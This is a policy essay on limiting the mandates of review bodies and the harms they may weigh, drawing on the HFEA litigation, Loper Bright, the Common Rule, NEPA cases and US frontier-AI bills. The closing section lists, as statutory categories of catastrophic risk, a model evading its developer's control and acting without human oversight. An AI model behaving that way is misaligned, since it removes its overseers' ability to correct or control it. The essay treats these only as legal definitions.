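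The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* combined the old and new purposes in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, which now lists eight "principal purposes". These extend to serious medical conditions that are not diseases. The HFEA may also license basic research if it thinks the knowledge might be usable against serious disease. Ministers can still add purposes by regulation, and the schedule no longer contains the sentence that limited what they could add.

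Parliament voted for each of these expansions, so they were not mission creep, and the original text has held up fairly well. In its *Memorandum to the Health Committee* (2014), the UK government judged that the 1990 Act "had stood the test of time well" in a fast-moving science. The list of purposes lasted about ten years before anyone added to it and eighteen before Parliament rewrote it. But every change to the list broadened it, and changes were easiest where the Act had given ministers a quicker route than passing a new Act.

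### Tissue typing and the word "suitable"

The best-known dispute over the HFEA's powers concerned fertility treatment, for which Parliament had listed permitted practices rather than research purposes. One item covered practices "to determine whether embryos are suitable" for placing in a woman. Raj and Shahana Hashmi's young son, Zain, had beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder that required regular transfusions. According to Progress Educational Trust's *What the House of Lords Hashmi ruling really means*, their clinic asked the HFEA for permission to test embryos created by in vitro fertilization, first to find those free of the disease and then, by tissue typing, to find one whose umbilical cord blood could treat Zain. The HFEA agreed, under strict guidelines, and Josephine Quintavalle's campaign group, Comment on Reproductive Ethics (CORE), took it to court.

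CORE accepted the first test but argued that the HFEA had no power to allow the second, tissue typing. In the High Court's *R (Quintavalle) v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2002), the judge quoted the law, which let the HFEA grant "the following and no other licences". Any practice allowed by a treatment license also had to be necessary or desirable for treatment services, which the Act defined as services that help women to carry children. The judge agreed with CORE because tissue typing served only to produce a child whose tissue matched an older sibling's, and he did not see how that helped a woman to carry a child.

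The Court of Appeal reversed him in 2003. It reasoned that pregnancy and birth were steps toward a larger family life, so a test that made a woman willing to have the child could count as assisting her. In April 2005 five judges of the House of Lords, then the highest court, unanimously ruled for the HFEA. The meaning of "suitable" depends on its context, according to the summary of the judgment in *Quintavalle v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority*, and that context included the Warnock report, the committee study on which Parliament had based the Act. The committee had expected techniques to develop and wanted an authority to deal with ethically sensitive ones as they arose.

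In a passage quoted in *Law lords give the go ahead for creation of "saviour siblings"* (Dyer, 2005), Lord Hoffmann followed this reasoning to conclude that Parliament had let the HFEA decide whether to allow even sex selection for social reasons. He therefore could not say that the Act ruled out selection for any other characteristic the mother wanted, however unlikely the HFEA was to allow it. Lord Brown offered the reassurance that Parliament would surely act at once if the HFEA ever proposed purely social selection.

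Critics could fairly call this mission creep. Parliament had drawn up a strict list of permitted practices because the subject was contentious, and it had not voted for tissue typing. *Quintavalle*, an article hostile to the ruling, argues that the judges "widely misinterpreted" strict provisions and so brought social selection of embryos into law. CORE had warned in court about parents choosing hair and eye color, and Lord Hoffmann's reading created no legal barrier to that.

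The reply is that CORE's own definition already judged embryos by what sort of child would result. CORE took "suitable" to mean capable of becoming a healthy child free of abnormalities, but an embryo with beta thalassaemia can implant and come to term, so the test went beyond whether a pregnancy could succeed. The word "suitable" alone does not explain why health should count but a tissue match should not. The narrow reading would also have produced an odd law. Mrs. Hashmi could lawfully have conceived repeatedly, tested each fetus and ended every pregnancy that did not match, as the Trust's commentary points out, but she could not have chosen among embryos in a dish.

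The judges' reading of the word seems the better one, but it barely limited the HFEA, mostly because of how the law was drafted. Parliament seems to have thought so too. In the 2008 revision it replaced the disputed phrase with a closed list of five purposes for which a clinic may test an embryo. One is finding a tissue match for a sick sibling, but not for the donation of a whole organ. Testing of the kind the Hashmis wanted therefore remained lawful, but the HFEA lost the discretion it had used to allow it. Parliament also banned sex selection except to avoid serious conditions that affect only or mainly one sex. Ministers may amend the list of tests by regulation, but they may not use that power to allow sex selection on grounds other than the child's health. The new text took effect in October 2009, four and a half years after the judgment.

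### Embryos that Parliament had not imagined

CORE's case was about what the HFEA could permit, but other disputes were about what it could regulate at all, which is closer to the trouble with review boards. The 1990 Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Cloning produces an embryo without fertilization, by moving the nucleus of a body cell into an emptied egg, and a campaigner for the Pro-Life Alliance argued that such embryos fell outside the Act. The House of Lords rejected the argument in 2003. According to the summary in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Lord Steyn took the view that Acts are generally "always speaking", meaning that courts apply their words to present-day conditions.

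In November 2006, teams at King's College London and Newcastle University applied for licenses to put human genetic material into animal eggs. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Fifth Report* of 2007, the HFEA consulted its science group, its ethics and law committee and an outside panel, and took legal advice twice. In January 2007 it decided that the resulting embryos were probably within its scope, mainly because they would carry a full human genome. A second test, whether the embryos were viable, came from a single sentence in one judge's opinion in the cloning case. The Commons committee pointed out that nobody could apply this test, since proving viability meant placing the embryo in a woman, which was illegal.

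The pressure to stretch the mandate came from outside the HFEA. Its chief executive had called for clearer legislation as early as 2002, and it postponed the two applications until it had consulted the public, partly because it feared a lawsuit. If it had refused to take them, the research might have gone unregulated. The health minister, Caroline Flint, told the committee that the regulator could "make judgments outside of what the legislation provides for" within the spirit of the law. The committee agreed that the HFEA should act within that spirit where its legal advice supported doing so, while Parliament decided the larger question. Parliament decided it in 2008 by creating a separate category of "human admixed embryos" with its own definition and licensing rules.

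When activities outside a mandate are not regulated at all, ministers, researchers and judges may each have good reasons to read the mandate broadly. A narrow list is therefore easier to keep narrow if another law covers what it leaves out.

### American courts after *Loper Bright*

Until 2024, the Chevron doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case, made it much easier for American agencies to stretch their mandates. If a court found a statute ambiguous, it had to accept any permissible reading by the agency that administered it, even if the judges preferred another. An agency with a narrow list of purposes could therefore choose the widest permissible meaning of an ambiguous word in that list, and a later head of the agency could choose a different one.

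The U.S. Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). By six votes to two, according to SCOTUSblog's page on the case, it held that courts must use their own judgment on whether an agency has stayed within its authority, and may not defer to the agency just because a statute is ambiguous. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an unclear statute still has "a single, best meaning" (quoted in the blog post *Statutory Interpretation*, 2024). He added, quoting an earlier decision, that this meaning is "fixed at the time of enactment." That sounds very different from Lord Steyn's "always speaking" approach, and it should help keep a narrow mandate narrow, because an agency can no longer widen its powers by reinterpreting a word.

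The contrast is smaller than it looks, because a fixed meaning can still cover new things. An American judge might well have found that "embryo" always included cloned ones. The best reading of a broad word is also broad, so if Congress tells a body to protect "public safety", *Loper Bright* will not limit its mandate to preventing catastrophes.

Early counts suggest that agencies now lose more often. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, a study of 1,558 agency interpretations reviewed by federal appeals courts from 2003 to 2013, found that the courts upheld 71 percent. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), a study for the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, covers cases from the fourteen months after the ruling. The group's summary, *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*, reports that agencies won on the statutory question 57 percent of the time and presents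 the fall as a sign of judges second-guessing agencies. *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), from Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a group on the other side, describes the same fall as the correction of agencies that had drifted beyond their statutes. In Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*, a Justice Department lawyer calls the agencies' win rates "pretty consistent" so far. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two percentages come from different sets of courts and cases, and agencies may since have stopped defending their weakest readings.

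According to the Center's summary, agencies do best when the court concludes that Congress meant to give them discretion, and worst when it finds the text unambiguous. Another lawyer in the Thomson Reuters article explains that a general power to make rules does not entitle an agency to deference, but a power that includes some discretion can. Much of the 1990 Act would grant the second kind of power, since it depends on what "appears to the Authority" to be necessary or desirable. An American drafter who wants a purpose list to limit a body should leave such phrases out of the sentences that define the body's scope, even if the body needs them elsewhere.

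### Missions set by announcement

A court can hold a body to its founding text only if the body has one. Several bodies that recently worked on AI and cybersecurity had no statute defining their mission, and officials changed or ended them quickly.

Britain created its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study the risks of advanced models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how official attention had moved to that subject from bias and discrimination, which dominated the British debate in the late 2010s. In September 2024 the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* urged the government to put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing, as an independent technical adviser without regulatory powers, and cautioned against defining its role only in terms of national security. As a warning, the paper cited the Centre for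 Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government founded in 2018. The Centre was supposed to become independent but never did, and the paper considers it less effective as a result.

In February 2025 ministers renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They did this with a press release, whereas the HFEA's scope had required an Act. Someone who wants such a body to concentrate on catastrophes may think the change an improvement, but the next minister can restore bias to its remit, or add job losses or copyright, in the same way. The government elected in 2024 had promised legislation on advanced AI, but Ritchie and colleagues found that it had not delivered any by July 2025.

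In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept its work testing models for national security risks and gained a new task, protecting American companies from burdensome regulation by foreign governments. That task has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. If a statute had limited the institute to a list of purposes, the department would have had to ask Congress before adding this one.

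The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents, modeling it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. Its 2024 report on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service identified the failures behind the breach. But the board existed under an executive order and could not compel anyone to give evidence. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members by memo while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. The National Transportation Safety Board, whose duties Congress wrote into law, has operated since 1967.

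Comparing the AI institutes with the HFEA is slightly unfair to the people who set them up. The institutes tested models largely by agreement with the developers, so a change of focus did not stop anyone's research, and officials who are still learning about a technology have good reason to want a flexible mission. A body with the power to forbid private research would generally need a statute anyway, but that statute could define its purposes so broadly that its head could still redirect the work by announcement.

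In 2010 ministers tried to get rid of the HFEA too. Earl Howe, a health minister, told the House of Lords that October that the government proposed to transfer the HFEA's functions to other bodies by the end of that Parliament (Hansard, *Human Fertilisation and Embryology*, 2010). Parliament had given the HFEA those functions by statute, so ministers needed Parliament's agreement to move them, and the transfer never happened. Peer reviewers still check whether each project meets the requirements of the 1990 Act, according to the HFEA's *Applying for a research licence*.

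## Limits on the harms a reviewer may weigh

A list of purposes determines which projects a body may review, but not which harms its members may consider when reviewing them. A harm limit is a rule on which harms they may or may not count, and drafters can write it in three ways.

A limit by kind restricts the reviewer to certain types of harm, so a body licensing reactors might count radiation but not noise. Under a limit by size, the reviewer ignores harms below a threshold. The Common Rule's definition of minimal risk sets such a threshold, covering risks no more likely or severe than those of daily life or a routine examination. Recent American AI laws set much higher thresholds, measured in deaths and dollars. A limit by causal distance excludes harms that reach people only through later events, such as someone else's decision.

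### The rule on long-range effects

The best-known limit on harms in research oversight excludes those that the research would cause only distantly. A review board weighs the risks to subjects against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), in HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. The rule gives effects on public policy as an example.

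Suppose an economist gives cash to 500 poor families to see whether the parents work fewer hours. The board may ask whether the families understand the terms and whether they will suffer when the money stops. It should not ask whether a legislature might read the results and cut welfare payments. The same paragraph also excludes harms that would have happened without the study, such as the side effects of a treatment that patients would have received anyway.

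The clause probably owes something to a dispute over doctors' fees in Georgia. Medicaid, the federal and state program that pays for poor Americans' health care, did not allow states to charge the poorest patients for basic services. But the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW, later HHS) could waive that requirement for an experiment likely to promote the program's objectives. In September 1975 Georgia asked to charge these patients $2 for most visits to a doctor or outpatient clinic, and half of what the state paid for the first day of a hospital stay, up to $25. The state wanted to know whether small charges would discourage care that people hardly needed. HEW approved the plan, and Medicaid patients sued.

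In *Crane v. Mathews* (1976), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia would not second-guess the Secretary's waiver. The patients had more success arguing that the charges were an experiment on human subjects that no review board had examined. Donald Chalkley, who ran HEW's Office for Protection from Research Risks and had helped draft the regulation, testified for the department that a human subject is someone "deliberately and personally imposed upon." He and the department accepted that the project's surveys of doctors and patients needed review, because an interview might cause shame or embarrassment. They argued that the charges did not need review, because a charge imposes only a financial burden.

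That was a limit on the kinds of harm that counted, but the department could not point to it in the regulation. The text defined a subject at risk as someone exposed to possible injury, "including physical, psychological, or social injury," which leaves room for other kinds. The judge thought it defied logic to review the questionnaires but not the charges, which might keep poor people from seeking necessary care. He ruled that the charges involved human subjects and left it to a board to decide whether they put anyone at risk. Two weeks later the department published the *Secretary's Interpretation of "Subject at Risk"* (1976), a formal reading of the term the board would have to apply. *Health Care Cost Containment Experiments*, a paper on three such lawsuits, reports that courts in the California and New York cases let the experiments continue because the Secretary had judged them helpful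 to the programs. The Georgia plaintiffs had an argument under the human-subjects regulation that did not depend on the Secretary's judgment.

The wording of the clause comes from the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which also wrote the Belmont Report. In the commission's *Institutional Review Boards* (1978), a comment on weighing risks and benefits excludes long-range effects from what the board should consider, such as the effect of research on "public policy affecting a segment of the population." The comment does not mention Georgia, so the connection is an inference from the timing and from the example, which fits a Medicaid experiment well.

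The clause would not have settled the Georgia case, though, because the $2 charge was the experiment itself and had an immediate effect on a patient who stayed home. The clause would have kept the board from considering what might follow if Washington copied the idea. That was a real possibility, since the official who recommended approval had noted the project's importance for national health insurance.

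The government dealt with the immediate harms through a waiver. HHS's *Waiver of Requirements as Applied to Medicaid Demonstration Projects Involving Cost-Sharing* (1982) exempted all experiments with Medicaid cost-sharing from the human-subjects regulation, effective the same day. The Secretary reasoned that any risk came only from changing people's benefits, which the law on experiments already allowed. He concluded that the only proper test was whether a project would promote Medicaid's objectives, a test he applied himself. He also cited the rapid growth of Medicaid's costs and new restrictions on federal payments to the states. The waiver thus left an official under pressure to save money to judge whether the savings hurt anyone. The 2021 edition of the regulation still carries a note about it.

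The commission thought that long-range effects might properly influence a university's own decision about whether to allow a study, and that the board could advise the university's leaders on them. The department included the prohibition in the regulation but left out the sentence about advice. University officials cannot approve a study that the board has refused, but they can refuse one that it has approved, so a university can still stop a study because of its possible long-range effects.

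The drafting is loose in other ways. The rule uses "should not" where it could have used "may not," and it does not define "long-range," which could refer to years or to the number of steps between a study and a harm. It also treats benefits and harms unequally. A vaccine trial's importance lies almost entirely in the later use of its results, and the board counts that importance in the trial's favor. But under the rule, the board should not consider whether someone could use the same results to make a disease more dangerous. A defender could answer that the board's job is to decide whether the subjects are taking risks for something worthwhile, and that the dangers of later use do not fall on them as subjects. That is a fair answer for a body that protects participants, but it would not work for one that protects the public.

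### Whether boards obey it

Boards do not seem to follow the rule strictly. Klitzman interviewed members and found some weighing long-term social harms, but the interviews do not show how often this happens. Board records are unlikely to reveal much more. A board's minutes must show the basis for any changes it requires, although its notice to the researcher only has to list them. But a member worried about a study's political effects can ask for a different design on scientific grounds without mentioning politics.

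In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the head of HHS, considered how far boards should weigh harm to people who are not research subjects. It reported, without giving figures, that boards regularly consider such harm "despite the lack of a clear regulatory mandate." The criteria for approving research mention only risks to subjects, although other parts of the regulation protect fetuses and require reports of unexpected problems involving risks "to subjects or others." SACHRP noted that nothing in the regulation prohibits boards from reviewing risks to non-subjects and advised them to do so.

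This is a familiar route for mission creep, from silence in the text to common practice to official advice. The committee knew this and used the phrase "mission creep" itself, but it had good examples of harm to people who were not research subjects. Starting in 1975, the US government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from the men in the Tuskegee study. A board that counted only harm to subjects would have had to ignore these relatives. Someone who volunteers for a vaccine trial could likewise infect a partner who never agreed to the risk. A rule that made reviewers overlook such direct and serious harms would be hard to defend.

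SACHRP proposed that boards consider harm to non-subjects only when the risk is more than minimal and reasonably foreseeable. Where another committee already handles a danger, such as radiation or biological hazards, the board should be able to rely on that committee. SACHRP also proposed that the harm must be causally close to the research, and took the rule on long-range effects as "a useful boundary" for this test.

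SACHRP gives the hypothetical example of a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. A board should consider that the study might stigmatize families of juvenile offenders. The results might also lead to policies that put those families under surveillance, but the board should ignore this because it is speculative and depends on other people's decisions. In another example, a subject infects a relative, who then has a toxic reaction to an unusual treatment. The board should consider the infection but not the reaction.

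The line is hard to see when one compares the committee's examples. It lists a genetic study of dementia as a risk to non-subjects partly because relatives might face discrimination when they apply for life insurance. Yet in discussing research on a cluster of suicides, it calls the denial of life insurance to the subjects' families causally remote. One difference is that a gene reveals something about the relative's own health, but in both cases an insurer has to learn of the research and act on it. The committee also lists a study of whether credit scores predict the performance of young doctors, because the study might worsen discrimination against poorer applicants. That could happen only if hospitals applied the findings, which looks very much like a long-range effect of applying knowledge.

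If an expert committee cannot apply the boundary consistently within one document, a local board is unlikely to do better. Causal distance depends on how the reviewer divides events into steps. "The study stigmatizes poor applicants" has one step, while "hospitals read the study, change their hiring and reject poor applicants" has three, and both can describe the same event.

SACHRP's floor for size is easier to apply, because everyone has some idea of the risks of daily life. The Common Rule's definition of minimal risk refers to both the probability and the magnitude of harm, and a size limit needs both. A floor that mentioned only magnitude would do little to restrain a reviewer of catastrophes, because an imaginative enough story can connect almost any project to a huge disaster. If the floor also covered probability, the reviewer would have to show that the disaster was likely enough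 to matter.

### A second reviewer at Stanford

When a law stops one reviewer from weighing a harm, people who care about that harm may create another reviewer. Stanford University did this for AI research, as Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and colleagues (2021) describe in *Ethics and Society Review*. They argue that review boards were built to protect research subjects, which leaves harm to society largely unexamined. For example, a team could train a hiring program on public data without involving any human subject as the Common Rule defines one. Even if the team needed a board's approval, under the rule the board should not consider what the program might do to job applicants years later.

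Researchers must complete the Ethics and Society Review before a participating grant program releases their money. The first such program was run by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal, in which they describe the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the world, and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of faculty members from different fields reads the statement and discusses it with the researchers, who may have to revise it.

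In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. The issues it raised most often were harm to minority groups, the inclusion of diverse stakeholders, dual use (the possibility that others would use the work for harm) and the representation of different groups in datasets. All researchers who answered a survey were willing to submit future projects to the panel, and 58 percent felt that the process had influenced the design of their research.

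These results are encouraging but limited. So few people responded that the 95 percent confidence interval for the 58 percent runs from 37 to 77 percent. Colleagues at the respondents' own university ran the process, and it was tied to their funding, which may have made them polite. Bernstein and colleagues measured whether researchers changed their plans, not whether the changes prevented any harm, which would be very hard to measure.

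The Stanford panel is a mixed precedent for harm limits. It may help review boards keep to their subjects, since a member who is worried about society can be told that another panel handles it, though nobody has tested whether this happened at Stanford. But researchers now have to pass one more review, and its subject, "risks to society", is much wider than the old board's and has no limit by kind, size or distance. Limiting the harms one body may weigh therefore does not limit the total amount of review. A legislature that wants to restrain review as a whole has to consider which other bodies will take up the harms it rules out.

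One useful restraint on the panel is that it can hold up only grants from programs that choose to take part, so a researcher with other funding can carry on without the panel.

### Heated water

In the late 1960s, a utility wanted to build the Vermont Yankee nuclear reactor on the Connecticut River. New Hampshire, across the river, feared that the discharged cooling water would be warm enough to damage the river. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed reactors, refused to consider this harm because it held that its duty to protect public health and safety covered the special hazards of radiation, not heat. In *New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1969), a federal appeals court agreed, but regretted that Congress had not provided for anyone to weigh such effects in time.

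The AEC read "health and safety" as covering only radiation hazards, though the phrase could have covered much more. An agency eager to expand would have chosen the broader reading. But the AEC also had the job of promoting nuclear power, and each additional harm it considered could delay a reactor. Reviewers therefore do not always expand their mandates, and they may prefer to consider fewer harms when their body's success depends on the industry it reviews.

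Congress removed the limit without amending the AEC's own law. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in January 1970, required all federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement of environmental effects before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The AEC's rules for complying let its hearing boards ignore environmental effects other than radiation unless somebody raised them, and accept other agencies' certificates on matters such as water quality without further review. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a federal appeals court rejected these rules and required the AEC to weigh the environmental costs itself, whether or not anyone objected.

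Congress then took away part of that work. Its 1972 amendments to the water pollution law made the Environmental Protection Agency and the states responsible for limiting discharges, including heat, and barred licensing agencies from using NEPA to second-guess those limits. Specialists now reviewed discharges into the river, and the reactor licensors no longer had to duplicate their work.

The AEC's limit existed only as an interpretation, and a general statute that applied to every agency overrode it. Nobody had to win a debate about whether reactor licensing should consider harm to fish. An explicit limit would have fared better, particularly if it stated that it applied despite any other law on what agencies must consider. A later Congress could still repeal an explicit limit, but it would have to do so knowingly.

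### Narrowing by causal distance

NEPA has no list of harms, and almost any project affects the environment somehow. The Supreme Court has set most of the limits, largely based on how remote a harm is from the project that causes it.

The first important case, *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), also involved a reactor. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operator wanted to restart the plant's undamaged reactor. A residents' group argued that the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had to consider the psychological harm that the restart would cause to frightened neighbors. The Court unanimously disagreed. It accepted that the fear might damage people's health, but held that NEPA covers only effects with a reasonably close causal connection to a change in the physical environment. This harm came from the perception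 of a risk that might never materialize. The Court compared the requirement to proximate cause, the rule in injury law that a careless person is not liable for every remote consequence of a mistake.

*Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004) added a test based on the reviewer's powers. The president intended to let Mexican trucks operate throughout the United States, and a federal agency wrote safety rules for them without studying the pollution from the additional trucks. The Court unanimously held that the agency did not have to study the pollution, because it had no power to keep out trucks that met the safety requirements. This was so even though the trucks could not enter until the agency had acted. Since the agency could do nothing about the pollution, studying it would not have informed any decision the agency had to make.

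This is a sensible rule for drafters to borrow. A reviewer who cannot lawfully act on a harm has no reason to demand information about it. The rule is also easier to apply than a test of causal distance, because it depends on the text of the reviewer's powers. But it restrains only a body whose powers are already narrow, since a board that can refuse a project for any reason can act on every harm.

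In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court went further. A federal board had prepared an environmental statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved a railway of about 88 miles to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. An appeals court found the statement inadequate because the board had not fully examined the effects of the extra drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that the board did not have to study the effects of separate projects that others might build or expand, and that courts should defer substantially to agencies' judgments about how much to study. Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground of *Public Citizen*, because the board could not have refused the railway over what people would do with the oil.

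These cases restrain the people who sue agencies more than the agencies themselves. They allow an agency to ignore a remote harm but don't forbid it to consider one. An agency could probably still write at length about distant refineries, and the deference in *Seven County* would protect that choice. This suits environmental law, where much of the pressure to count more harms came from opponents in court, but it would do little to restrain a review board whose own members want to count more. That requires a prohibition like the one in the Common Rule, but with firmer wording than "should not."

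### Three premises

The Court's reasoning in *Metropolitan Edison* contains most of the general argument for harm limits. The Court worried about effects too remote to trace, agencies needing expertise far from their assigned work, and opponents using environmental review to reargue policy disputes they had lost. Each worry supports a premise of that argument, and some premises are stronger than others.

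Nobody can reliably predict the distant effects of research, so a reviewer who weighs them is guessing. Reviewers will also tend to guess pessimistically because they fear blame.

The objection is that a harm's causal distance does not determine how predictable it is. SACHRP concedes that a harm can be highly probable and still causally remote. When patients in the Georgia experiment asked for an early injunction, the judge found the evidence that they would go without food or medicine too speculative, though that harm was only one step away. The experiment's effect on policy was several steps away, but it was the whole reason for doing the experiment. Some misuse is also remote but foreseeable. If a laboratory publishes a recipe for a more contagious virus, the harm depends on a stranger's decision, but nobody would be surprised if a stranger tried it.

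This objection seems decisive for a body concerned with catastrophic AI risk. Most of the disasters it would exist to prevent involve an intervening person or event, such as a criminal who uses a model to attack a power grid months after its release. A rule against counting long-range effects would exclude most of these disasters from review. The body instead needs limits on the kind and size of harm, with a requirement that the danger be reasonably likely. Numerical limits would also help prevent the stretching of definitions that Levari and colleagues observed in their mock review boards, since numbers are harder to reinterpret than adjectives.

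One argument for limiting the harms a reviewer may weigh is competence. A review board of scientists and a few outsiders has no special knowledge of how a legislature will use a study of welfare payments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had engineers but no psychiatrists, was similarly ill-equipped to judge psychological harm. A body that judges matters it does not understand will either make mistakes or hire more staff, who will then find more to review.

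But a reviewing body can acquire competence. The national commission expected boards to bring in consultants where they lacked expertise, and Stanford assembled a suitable panel from its own faculty. The argument is also somewhat circular, since an agency that never has to consider heated water has little reason to employ anyone who understands rivers. The premise is stronger as a claim that another body is more competent to judge the harm. After 1972 the reactor licensors could leave limits on heated water to another agency because it was better placed to set them. Where no such agency exists, the premise supports creating one or training the existing reviewer, not ignoring the harm.

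**Freedom from political veto.** A board that could refuse a study because of what the public might conclude from it would have power over political argument. In the name of preventing harm, a member who opposed charging the poor for medical care could have blocked Georgia's experiment to keep it from producing evidence, and a member who favored such charges could block a study likely to discredit them.

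Leaving a harm out can be just as political as weighing it. The AEC's refusal to consider warm water helped the industry the agency was supposed to promote, and the 1982 waiver left the interests of Medicaid patients to an official who was trying to control Medicaid's costs. The Common Rule does not prevent political vetoes either, because it lets university officials refuse a study that their board has approved without giving reasons.

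Even so, this is the strongest of the three premises. The officials who decide what to do with research findings are at least somewhat answerable to voters, and they can change their minds when the findings turn out to be wrong. A veto before the research begins leaves no findings to debate. The premise is most convincing when the feared harm would come from persuading people, as in research on welfare, drugs or crime. It is much weaker when the research could cause harm directly, as with a virus or a program that can disable a power grid, because people can get hurt without any public debate going wrong. A harm limit could follow that distinction by barring reviewers from counting harms that would occur only because the research changed people's opinions or a government's policies.

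## How AI laws and bills define catastrophic risk

American lawmakers have begun to limit which harms AI laws cover, mostly by defining one term, "catastrophic risk." The most detailed federal definition is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers would have to report certain incidents to the Commerce Department. Larger ones would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor to check that they follow it. The very largest would have to hire a licensed private organization to judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions are adequate. Nearly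 all these duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, so it determines most of what reviewers may look for.

### The definition in the FRONTIER Act

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

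- provides help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight or intervention
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

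The figures exclude harms below a certain size. The list limits the kinds of harm covered, but by what the model does rather than what people suffer. The words "materially contribute" limit how remote a cause can be, but they do not exclude harm that depends on someone else's decision, so the definition avoids the problem with the Common Rule's clause on long-range effects.

The bill also requires the risk to be foreseeable and material, but it sets no minimum probability. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether a one-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic is material. They could also broaden the meaning of "material" over time, as people on the mock review boards did with "unethical," without changing the numbers in the bill.

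The size limit also excludes less than it seems to, because the figures refer to potential harm. A model that helps an attacker injure 12 people may still pose a catastrophic risk, because the same help could have led to 500 injuries.

The bill's definition of an imminent risk weakens the limit further. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only over an "imminent catastrophic risk," which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk." Because those adjectives describe the risk rather than the disaster, a model on sale today that might help somebody build a weapon in three years arguably poses a present risk, and the Secretary could call that imminent.

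The other definition sets the standard for the licensed reviewers, who must ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill limits which risks count but not which benefits, so a reviewer would have to put a value on everything useful that a model does, from cancer research to homework help. That is a much broader task than assessing catastrophic risk.

The bill also has a gap in how it treats public information. The exclusion doesn't count what people can learn from other foundation models (the bill's term for general-purpose AI models), so a developer can't defend itself by pointing to a competitor's model. But the item on weapons depends only on whether the help is "publicly available," and doesn't rule out other models as a source. A developer could argue that any help a rival's free chatbot gives is already public.

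### California, New York, Illinois and Anthropic

Much of this wording comes from California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. Its definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in the online archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is nearly the same as the federal one, with a few important differences in wording.

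Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and would be regulated by the federal law, has given members of Congress a draft bill with a shorter list of risks, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under that draft, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of a listed kind, and outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report any "imminent enumerated risk."

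| | FRONTIER Act (bill) | California SB 53 (law) | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Weapons | Non-public help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons | "Expert-level" help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
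| Acting without human oversight | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion, theft | Same | Cyberattack |
| Escape | Evading the control of developer or user | Same | Escaping the developer's control |

California's "expert-level" test and the federal "not publicly available" test can lead to different results. If a model told a would-be poisoner which small laboratory leaves its storeroom unlocked, that information would probably not count in California, because it takes no expertise, but it could count under the federal bill.

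Anthropic's list, as the law firm summarizes it, would not cover a model that helped somebody make nerve gas, or one that stole money on its own without a cyberattack or an escape. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a short list, and the summary gives no reason for omitting chemical weapons.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are close to California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three state laws with the Great American AI Act, the long discussion draft from which Obernolte and Trahan took the FRONTIER Act. It finds that the definitions of catastrophic risk largely align and that the state laws require a single incident. The sponsors added this requirement to the FRONTIER Act after publishing the discussion draft without it. The change decides one of the hardest cases below.

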